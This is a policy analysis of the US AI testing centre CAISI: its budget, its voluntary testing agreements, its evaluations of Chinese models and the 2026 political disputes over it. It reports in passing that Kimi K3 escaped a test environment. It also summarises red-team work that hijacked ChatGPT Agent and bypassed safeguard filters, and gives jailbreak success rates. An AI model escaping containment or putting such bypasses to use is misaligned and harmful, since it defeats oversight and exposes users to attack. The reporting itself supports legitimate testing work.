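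Carrigan's findings on agencies with competing goals suggest this risk is real. The centre's position within the Commerce Department adds to it. Transformer notes that Commerce's primary mission is to create the conditions for economic growth, which could sometimes conflict with safety testing. It also reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the energy, defence or state department for this reason. Defence and foreign policy officials have their own priorities, so a move might only replace one conflict with another.

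The conflict may be milder than in Carrigan's cases. The offshore drilling agency could approve or penalise the companies it promoted, whereas CAISSI can do neither. Its two missions may also help each other, as Carrigan's formal model allows. A friendly relationship may get it earlier access to models, since a company that expects help with foreign regulators has one more reason to let American testers in.

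The idea of helping industry also predates the second Trump administration. The U.S. Department of Commerce argued that "Safety fosters innovation" when it published the safety institute's strategy in 2024. That is probably true over several years, since customers avoid products they don't trust, but the two goals can conflict in the week before a launch, when fixing a flaw means losing time to a competitor. The 2024 strategy treated safety as the way to get innovation, while the 2025 list makes promoting American industry a task in itself.

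The UK institute's founding paper, by contrast, separated testing from the promotion of AI and did not instruct testers to oppose foreign regulation. A tester in London could cite that paper to resist pressure to favour domestic companies, whereas CAISSI's list of tasks would support both sides of the argument.

### Money and staff

CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026, according to Transformer. Congress appropriated $10 million of this. The rest came from a $10 million loan that the centre is spreading over two years. The loan is from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. Without new funding, the centre's budget will fall by about a third when the loan runs out.

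A figure of $55 million has also circulated for 2026, but it may cover AI work across the whole of NIST. Transformer's ratio of almost six to one between British and American funding fits the smaller figure of $15 million for CAISI. If a pound is worth $1.33, the UK institute's £66 million a year is about $88 million, which is 5.9 times $15 million but only about 1.6 times $55 million.

| Resource | US centre, 2026 | UK institute, 2026 |
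|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | About $15 million | £66 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |
| Computing | Possible help from other agencies, such as the Energy Department | Priority access to public facilities worth over £1.5 billion |
| Source of the money | One appropriation and a temporary loan | A ministerial promise to maintain funding until the end of the decade, with conditions |

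Transformer does not give a headcount for CAISI. If its staff comparison refers to the UK institute's technical staff, CAISI had about 30 people, roughly as many as the UK institute had technical researchers in May 2024. The UK institute lists more than £15 million for grants, which exceeds CAISI's entire budget for 2026, though the grant money may cover several years.

The comparison makes the American government look weaker than it is. CAISI can work with specialists elsewhere in NIST and in other agencies, and the Energy Department has national security expertise and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. According to Transformer, the centre's small staff is widely regarded as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The UK institute also spends part of its money on research into subjects such as persuasion and alignment, so not all of its funding advantage goes into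 testing models.

Even so, about 30 people would have trouble with six broad tasks. Uplift studies are slow, and each assessment of a Chinese model uses specialists who could be testing an American one before its release. Clearer priorities would help staff use their time well but would not give them more time. If CAISI leaves a danger untested, its budget may explain the gap better than the wording of its remit does.

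No statute sets out the centre's responsibilities, so officials or Congress can reverse decisions about its tasks and funding. Proposals in Congress during 2026 ranged from $20 million to $100 million for the centre. The higher sum would be more than the UK institute receives. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do much the same work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

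## US testing agreements and published evaluations

The US centre gets early access to models through voluntary agreements with five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The public knows these agreements mainly from short announcements, one of which the Commerce Department later removed from its website. The cooperation has led to security fixes, most clearly in 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic repaired weaknesses that government testers had found. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but has published very few of them. Most of its reports are about Chinese models, which it can usually download without asking permission.

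### The 2024 agreements and their renegotiation

On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive the company's "major new models" before and after their release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure the models' abilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. The US institute planned to work closely with the UK AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

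Jackson (2024) points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. The institute could not have sued a company that broke its promise by withholding a model. The announcement also left "major new models" undefined, so a company could have argued that an upgrade to an existing model was not new. Anthropic did not make that argument. The first model the institute tested and reported on under the agreements was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the same name as its predecessor.

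The institute had linked the agreements to President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The agreements survived, but by May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated them to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies these as the two agreements from 2024. A spokesperson told Axios that both partnerships were "ongoing" under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

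Neither CAISI's announcement nor the spokesperson's statement explained what had changed. The 2024 announcement was about safety across "a range of risk areas", while CAISI described its 2026 agreements in terms of national security, so the new memoranda probably cover fewer subjects. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies also used the talks to reduce the access they gave, or whether CAISI used them to get more.

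### The May 2026 agreements

CAISI announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The table shows what NIST disclosed in the announcement and what it left out.

| Subject | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Government testers can evaluate models before and after release | How early they get a model and how long they can keep testing it |
| Safeguards | Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced safeguards or none | Whether any developer has to do so |
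| Classified testing | The agreements support it | Which agency leads it and how much the developer learns about the results |
| Feedback | Experts from several agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a national security group that CAISI convenes; one aim is "voluntary product improvements" | When developers receive findings and whether they have to reply |
| Exit | Nothing | How long the agreements last, how either side can leave, and what happens to material already shared |
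| Publication | Nothing | Who decides whether the public sees a result |

The missing information about timing matters most for test quality. A developer that hands over a model four days before launch has given pre-release access, but on the UK institute's timetable four days is barely enough for light automated tests. A company that withdraws from its agreement a week before a launch could avoid testing altogether, unless the agreement has a notice period.

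Other organisations have read the same announcement differently. NIST wrote that the agreements "enable" government evaluation, which leaves open whether a company must take part each time. Reuters reported that the companies "would hand over" new models before deploying them, which sounds like a firm commitment. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, an entry in a technology policy database, classifies the agreements as a "testing requirement", though nothing in the announcement requires a test.

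The agreements may be far more precise than the announcement. Companies that share unreleased models normally want detailed terms on confidentiality and security, and the testers presumably know what they can ask for. If so, the announcement's vagueness would mainly be a problem for the public and Congress, who cannot judge whether a developer has honored its agreement.

The support for classified testing fits the broader reading of CAISI's task list, under which CAISI can join classified evaluations led by another agency.

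In spring 2026 Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities. CAISI and the National Security Agency could already use it, but the agency responsible for protecting civilian government networks could not, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*. Because the model was unreleased, good relations with developers may have helped CAISI more than a general right to test would have.

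### The missing announcement

Within a week the announcement had disappeared. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters on 11 May, in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, that the link first led to an error message and then to CAISI's general website. Spokespeople for the Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions about the removal. The page the link now opened did not include the terms of the testing arrangement, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

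CAISI's own staff may not have known why the page was removed. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that they were told to take it down without an explanation. At the time, the administration was arguing about who should evaluate AI models. National security aides wanted a bigger role for the intelligence agencies, and Commerce officials opposed them, according to *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku. The dispute could explain the removal, but nobody has produced evidence that it does.

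Nobody has reported that the agreements ended. A shorter version of the announcement survives in a bulletin that NIST had already emailed to subscribers. In late 2026, NIST's list of the centre's publications still included its agreements with a non-profit and with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. The list did not include the agreements with the three developers.

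Deleting a web page about an agreement makes the agreement harder to enforce through publicity, although its terms stay the same. In 2024, British MPs sought to use publicity to penalize developers that had reportedly withheld models. A member of Congress who wanted to make a similar complaint about xAI would now have to cite an old email or a copy of the page on another website.

### Joint tests and the repairs that followed

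In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models together, share access and research, and exchange staff, according to the AI Security Institute. They published a joint evaluation of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and one of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Both models are now far behind the frontier, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the tests showed that two governments could examine the same unreleased model and publish their findings together.

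In 2025 the two bodies spent more time trying to break developers' safeguards, and the developers made repairs in response. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two pieces of this work. In one, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and a computer on a person's behalf. Its testers found two previously unknown security flaws, which they at first thought attackers could not use. They then got past the product's protections by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

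CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent helped its team understand the system, but the team attacked the released version, and the flaws still reached the public. The repair was nonetheless impressively fast, and the case shows that CAISI could find serious problems with a small staff. The centre's absence from some developers' lists of vulnerabilities in 2026 is therefore less likely to reflect a lack of skill.

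The UK institute worked on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute's testers unfinished versions of the safeguards, models without some of their usual restrictions, and the written reasoning of the systems that monitor users. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers filed more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed its software, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters. OpenAI says the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. The testers found some weaknesses only because OpenAI had given them information and switched off its system for banning accounts, so an ordinary attacker would have had a harder time.

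Anthropic gave US and UK government testers access to several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get dangerous help from a model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found weaknesses before and after the filters went into use. Anthropic fixed some individually, but one attack exposed a more general problem, so the company restructured its safeguards. Anthropic does not say which government found which weakness.

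These descriptions come from companies that benefit from appearing responsible and choose which failures to disclose. CAISI (2025) confirmed that its work had led to "concrete security improvements", but its statement was only a few paragraphs long and referred readers to the companies for details. Still, the companies admitted specific flaws and described specific repairs, which is better evidence than a general statement that they value outside testing.

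The work also supports the case for loose, voluntary arrangements. OpenAI and CAISI first measured what models could do in hacking, chemistry and biology, then extended their partnership to the security of a product without needing a new law. The UK institute's work with OpenAI began before CAISI got its new name in June 2025 and continued afterwards. But this evidence, like the rest of the voluntary record, comes only from companies that wanted to take part.

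### Evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's instructions on Chinese models are much more specific. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the AI Action Plan directs the centre to research frontier models from China and publish its evaluations. The centre has published six reports on these models.

| Published | Model and developer | Main finding |
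|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Behind the best American model on almost every test |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | About eight months behind the frontier |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Similar to an American model six months older overall, and to one four months older at hacking |
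| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), with the UK institute | Well behind the leading American models at hacking |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |

To estimate how far behind a model is, CAISI uses a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

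p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty matches its ability. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times better. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have a chance of about 93%.

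A single ability score hides differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on competition mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. On a test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. A user who needs a model for mathematics would therefore learn little from the eight-month figure.

The figure is still useful because DeepSeek's own results, on tests it chose to report, put V4 Pro only about two months behind. CAISI fixed its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. A government tester can do this well when a developer's comparison is flattering and needs correcting, and open weights let it do so without the developer's permission.

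These reports also have a political purpose. When CAISI published its first one, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Much of the evidence did favour the American models. When CAISI used a common technique for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also measured how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and in its next report it found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English.

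Later reports include findings that fit Lutnick's message less well. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that publicly known attacks never succeeded in hijacking agents based on GLM-5.2. These findings suggest that staff report what they measure, although politicians chose Chinese models as the subjects of published reports.

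The GLM-5.2 assessment also shows why one kind of safety test is not enough. The model refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests it was given, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI had it build working attacks without an obviously malicious purpose. Someone who downloads the model can also remove its safeguards entirely.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, so it needed nothing from Z.ai. To compare the models' full abilities, it tested Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without their external filters, which ordinary customers cannot switch off. Even the reports on Chinese models therefore seem to depend on cooperation from American developers, and they would be less informative without it.

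CAISI does not always publish quickly. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 came out on 17 September 2026, almost five weeks after Z.ai released the model on 14 August. Researchers at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, published their own results on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

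### The Kimi K3 assessment in detail

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 was much faster. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, giving defenders a rough estimate of the model's hacking ability four days before the deadline for the weights.

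The testers used two main tests. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the first, ExploitBench, which contains 41 security flaws from V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target. The second test was The Last Ones, the UK institute's simulated attack on a corporate network.

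| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress in The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | None reported | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The exact ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 earned its 32.2% for the earlier stages of an attack and never reached full control, so the score is not the share of targets it broke into. The gap with the American models is therefore larger than the percentages suggest, because an attacker who can only crash a browser is much less dangerous than one who can take over the computer.

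Kimi K3's result on The Last Ones is less reassuring. It completed the whole attack once, so it can break into a small, weakly defended network if somebody gives it a way in. GPT-5.5 had completed the attack in only 2 of 10 attempts that spring. On this measure, a model that anyone would soon be able to download did almost as well as one of the best closed models had a few months earlier.

Neither result is precise. With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be from below 1% to about 45%. The ExploitBench result is more precise, but with zero successes in 41 tasks, the true rate on similar tasks could still be as high as about 7%. ExploitBench also covers only one piece of software, and a model might do better or worse against others.

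Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the testers ran only some of their usual hacking tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, whereas they had used a wider range of tasks for the other models. The test on the simulated network was easier than a real attack because the network was undefended and its designers had deliberately included a route for the attacker. However, the testers limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, which may have lowered its score.

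The comparison with American models also needs care, because the testers had disabled those models' external filters, which the public normally cannot turn off. Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards. A criminal choosing between the products available that month would therefore have found a smaller gap than the one between 32.2% and 76.2%.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may be unusually weak at hacking because of how Moonshot trained it. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training a model on the stronger model's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would include few examples of hacking. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, Kimi K3 could be much closer to the frontier in biology or general programming, which the joint assessment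 did not test.

### More than 40 evaluations and few reports

In the May 2026 announcement, CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. By then it had published five reports on named models: the two joint tests from 2024 and three on Chinese models. It has since published three more, all on Chinese models.

The share of evaluations that have been published is uncertain because CAISI did not say what counts as one evaluation. One report on DeepSeek covered three models and 19 benchmarks, which could count as one evaluation or several. The announcement referred to "more than 40 such evaluations" directly after describing tests under the agreements with developers, so the total may include only those tests. If it does, the public has seen reports on two of them, or at most one in 20. If the total also includes tests of Chinese models, the share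 is at most about one in eight.

The centre has good reasons to keep some results private. A report on an unreleased model could reveal a company's plans, and a description of an unfixed flaw could help attackers. Tests that use classified information may have to stay secret. With about 30 people, the centre may also prefer to start the next test rather than write a public report on the last one.

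These reasons do not explain why the centre has published no separate report on an American model since 2024. Companies eventually release most of their models and repair many flaws. The UK institute works with some of the same developers under voluntary arrangements and published evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026, so developers' need for confidentiality evidently allows some publication.

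The centre's instructions are a more likely explanation. The AI Action Plan tells it to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and it has done so regularly. Its task list has no similar instruction for American models, and the centre is also supposed to be industry's main contact in government. A staff member who wants to publish an unflattering report on an American model has no clear duty to cite and may have to persuade both the company and the department. The imbalance might also have grown for another reason. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) referred to reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

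CAISI's public reports on Chinese models also include some results for American models, for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, includes a score of 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. But these comparisons don't show what CAISI told Anthropic about the model's safeguards, or whether Anthropic changed anything in response.

The figure of 40 evaluations is therefore a workload indicator, in Chun and Rainey's terms, and a poor measure of success. The 2025 work with OpenAI is far more informative, because readers know what the testers found, how serious it was and how quickly the company fixed it. CAISI could ask for similar disclosures in its agreements, delayed until developers have had time to fix the problems. The accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily published in 2025 suggest that at least some companies would accept this.

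## The US centre in 2026: leadership, publication and release decisions

The US centre lost two directors between April and July 2026, and in June administration officials reportedly told it to pause its public reports on AI models. That month the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off two models, and the government asked OpenAI to hold back a third. The centre apparently tested at least one of Anthropic's models shortly before the controls were imposed, but there is little sign that its results influenced the decision. None of these events required a change to the centre's task list.

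### Two directors in three months

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, which was still called CAISI. Burns held the post for four days. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns, which observers attributed partly to the White House's hostility towards Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

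*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* reports a milder account from a Commerce official, who said the department had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still joining (Mitchell, 2026). The department gave no reason for the change, so its account is consistent with Transformer's explanation but doesn't confirm it.

Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term, took the job instead. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months. Axios' *Scoop* reports that, according to a Commerce official, the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary. However, the April statement that Mitchell quotes called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Johnson notes in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department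 gave no details about the circumstances.

Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as the centre's acting director. Commerce expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks". By 8 November it had not done so, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so Raman had been running both NIST and the centre for more than three months.

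The centre kept working through the turnover. It announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI soon after Fall arrived, and published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 three days after Commerce confirmed Fall's resignation. The lack of a director probably matters more when the centre has to defend its findings or budget to the rest of the government.

Meanwhile, the White House was taking more control of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a report by The Information that, about six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and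 Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

By November, two former officials had told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Formally, the centre is still part of NIST, and NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes it as "reporting directly to the NIST Director". Staff with an awkward result might therefore have to satisfy both NIST and the White House.

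Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please technology companies, while others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. The UK institute's move to the prime minister's office raised the same possibilities. The American case gives more reason for concern because White House officials had already intervened in what the centre could publish.

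### The pause on publication

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that administration officials had directed the centre to pause its public reports on AI models. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause was to last while the government carried out Executive Order 14409, which the president had signed a week earlier. Staff could continue testing models and sharing results with other agencies.

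The reported reason was security, as officials were increasingly worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Attackers could use a public report on such a model to decide which product to steal or which safeguards to attack. The executive order also made the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency responsible for a classified testing process, and the NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. If the centre published scores from similar tests, it could reveal what the classified process was meant to keep secret.

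Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepted much of this reasoning but objected to the result. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Kratsios, he praised the NSA's expertise and agreed that adversaries might steal American technology. But he argued that the NSA and the centre should work together, and that published findings help outside researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to allow publication "to the extent possible", which would still let officials withhold anything they considered dangerous.

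The centre resumed publishing. NIST lists assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 from July and of GLM-5.3 from September, followed by guidance on handling incidents and running uplift studies. ABC News' statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

Neither Gizmodo nor Budd gives the instruction's exact wording, so its scope is uncertain. The instruction may have covered every model at first, before officials lifted it or made exceptions. In that case, it had little effect on reports about Chinese models. The centre published its DeepSeek V4 Pro report in May and its GLM-5.2 report in July, a shorter gap than the five months between its two previous reports.

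More probably, the instruction was aimed at American or unreleased models. The security argument applies most strongly to those, and all the later assessments concern Chinese models with downloadable weights. If this is right, the pause interrupted no regular public series, because the centre had published no separate report on an American model since 2024. It could still have blocked reports in preparation, and it made a return to the open practice of 2024 less likely.

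Security concerns also only partly justify the pause, because a report can give a model's overall score without describing how to repeat an attack. The UK institute, for example, warned the public by publishing its findings on GPT-6 Astra without waiting for a classified process to finish. American officials may have had information that justified more caution, but pausing all reports on a group of models withholds more than the few sensitive details that need protection.

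### An explicit instruction that lapsed

The pause also raised doubts about one of the clearest instructions given to the centre. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to study leading Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", to publish the results. The centre did so at first, in its 2025 reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking.

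In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna complained that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing information on content manipulation in its latest evaluations of Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 fits his description, since it covered only hacking.

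The centre kept publishing about Chinese models but seems to have dropped censorship, the subject the plan specifically named. The explanation may be harmless, since a team of about 30 people had only days to assess Kimi K3 before its weights became public, and hacking was the more urgent danger. The centre could also have continued to measure censorship and kept the results private.

In a letter, Khanna asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and why the administration had removed its leaders, deleted details of its testing agreements and blocked its reports. Khanna also argued that the centre needed a permanent director because Kimi K3 had recently escaped from another organisation's test environment. Some of the letter's claims go further than the evidence. Khanna described Fall as ousted, although Commerce had announced a resignation, and asked why officials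 had blocked the centre's assessments, despite quoting the July assessment of Kimi K3.

Khanna asked for an answer by 1 September, but a department does not have to reply to a letter from a member of the minority party. The Action Plan is a policy document, so the administration that wrote it can stop following it without asking Congress. Its wording made the subject clear, but "as appropriate" did not specify who should decide what to publish or on what grounds, so an official could halt the reports and still claim to be following the plan.

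The clear instruction still helped somewhat, because Khanna could quote the task and point out that recent reports had left it out. That would have been much harder if the plan had only told the centre to study "risks from foreign AI". A law requiring an annual report on censorship in Chinese models would have done more, because to drop the subject officials would have had to break the law or persuade Congress to change it.

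### How export controls took two models offline

On 12 June, a few days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to them. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone.

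The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies its two legal grounds:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
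- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Commerce has regularly sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. This one covered every foreigner in the world, which Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls unprecedented.

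The legal argument had several weak points. Export law covers "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, but the letter did not identify which item Anthropic's models were needed for. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Commerce had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it the power to control such access. Mayer Brown adds that the regulation on military intelligence is tied to specific countries, so it is an odd basis for a worldwide restriction. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

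The administration's concern was nonetheless serious. In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models (Kim, 2026, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*). Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Public accounts cited by Mayer Brown suggested that such a bypass could let users find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. If so, every extra day of public access gave attackers more time to use the model.

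Anthropic thought the danger was much smaller. It described the bypass as narrow and argued that other public models could find similar flaws without a bypass. It also pointed out that the US government, the UK institute and private testers had examined Fable 5 before launch and found no universal jailbreak, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. A safeguard can have specific weaknesses without failing against every kind of request, so this result is compatible with the vulnerabilities that the UK institute reported, and it did not rule out the problem that Amazon found.

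### What the centre contributed to the decision

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, gave Congress the official account in July. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He added that assessing models was the job of another part of the department, the testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026).

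Transformer reports that the centre's tests had little influence on the decision, although that answer makes the centre sound important. It says that Fall was briefed on the model's abilities and that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. In Transformer's account, the decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

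Both accounts could be partly true. Kessler told Congress which office assesses models, which does not confirm that the office recommended the order. The timing also suggests that the centre's results were not decisive. The centre had access to Fable 5 before launch, but Lutnick acted only after it, following Amazon's warning. Amazon took that warning to Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. The centre might have raised concerns that officials had no time to consider before the launch, but none of these accounts describes such a warning.

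Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally help review export licence applications, but Commerce does not need their approval to send an is-informed letter. This made a quick response possible, but it also meant that nobody had to compare the centre's test results with Amazon's findings and explain to other departments why a worldwide restriction was necessary.

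The centre may have had more influence on the decision to let the models return. Fall held technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick was at the G7 summit. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, after Commerce evaluated "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach the wrong users. Anthropic also promised to work with the government on protocols for releasing the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that the government lifted all the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

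Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The centre's staff were the obvious people to do the analysis, though Transformer credits Bessent and Wiles with pressing Commerce to reopen access. Lutnick spoke of approval even though no American law required a developer to get it before offering a model at home. Commerce had in effect created that requirement for one company by controlling foreigners' access.

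### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 without any known legal order. According to DW, the government asked OpenAI to limit the model to vetted partners. Mayer Brown describes what is evidently the same release without naming the company. By its account, the developer showed the government what its models could do and then, on 26 June, released them to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. The developer called this a "short-term step" and expected to make the models more widely available within weeks.

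| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Export licence required for all foreign nationals | Request to start with a small group of partners |
| Timing | Days after release | Before wider release |
| Legal basis | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | No known order |
| Who decided | Lutnick signed the order; Bessent, Wiles and others influenced the response | The reports name no official |
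| The centre's part | Tested before the shutdown, with little apparent influence | Peripheral, according to Transformer |

The administration's request to OpenAI was only partly voluntary. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen a government order lead Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer. Kessler later made the threat fairly explicit. When a member of Congress asked how the government could make the next company cooperate, Kessler replied that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

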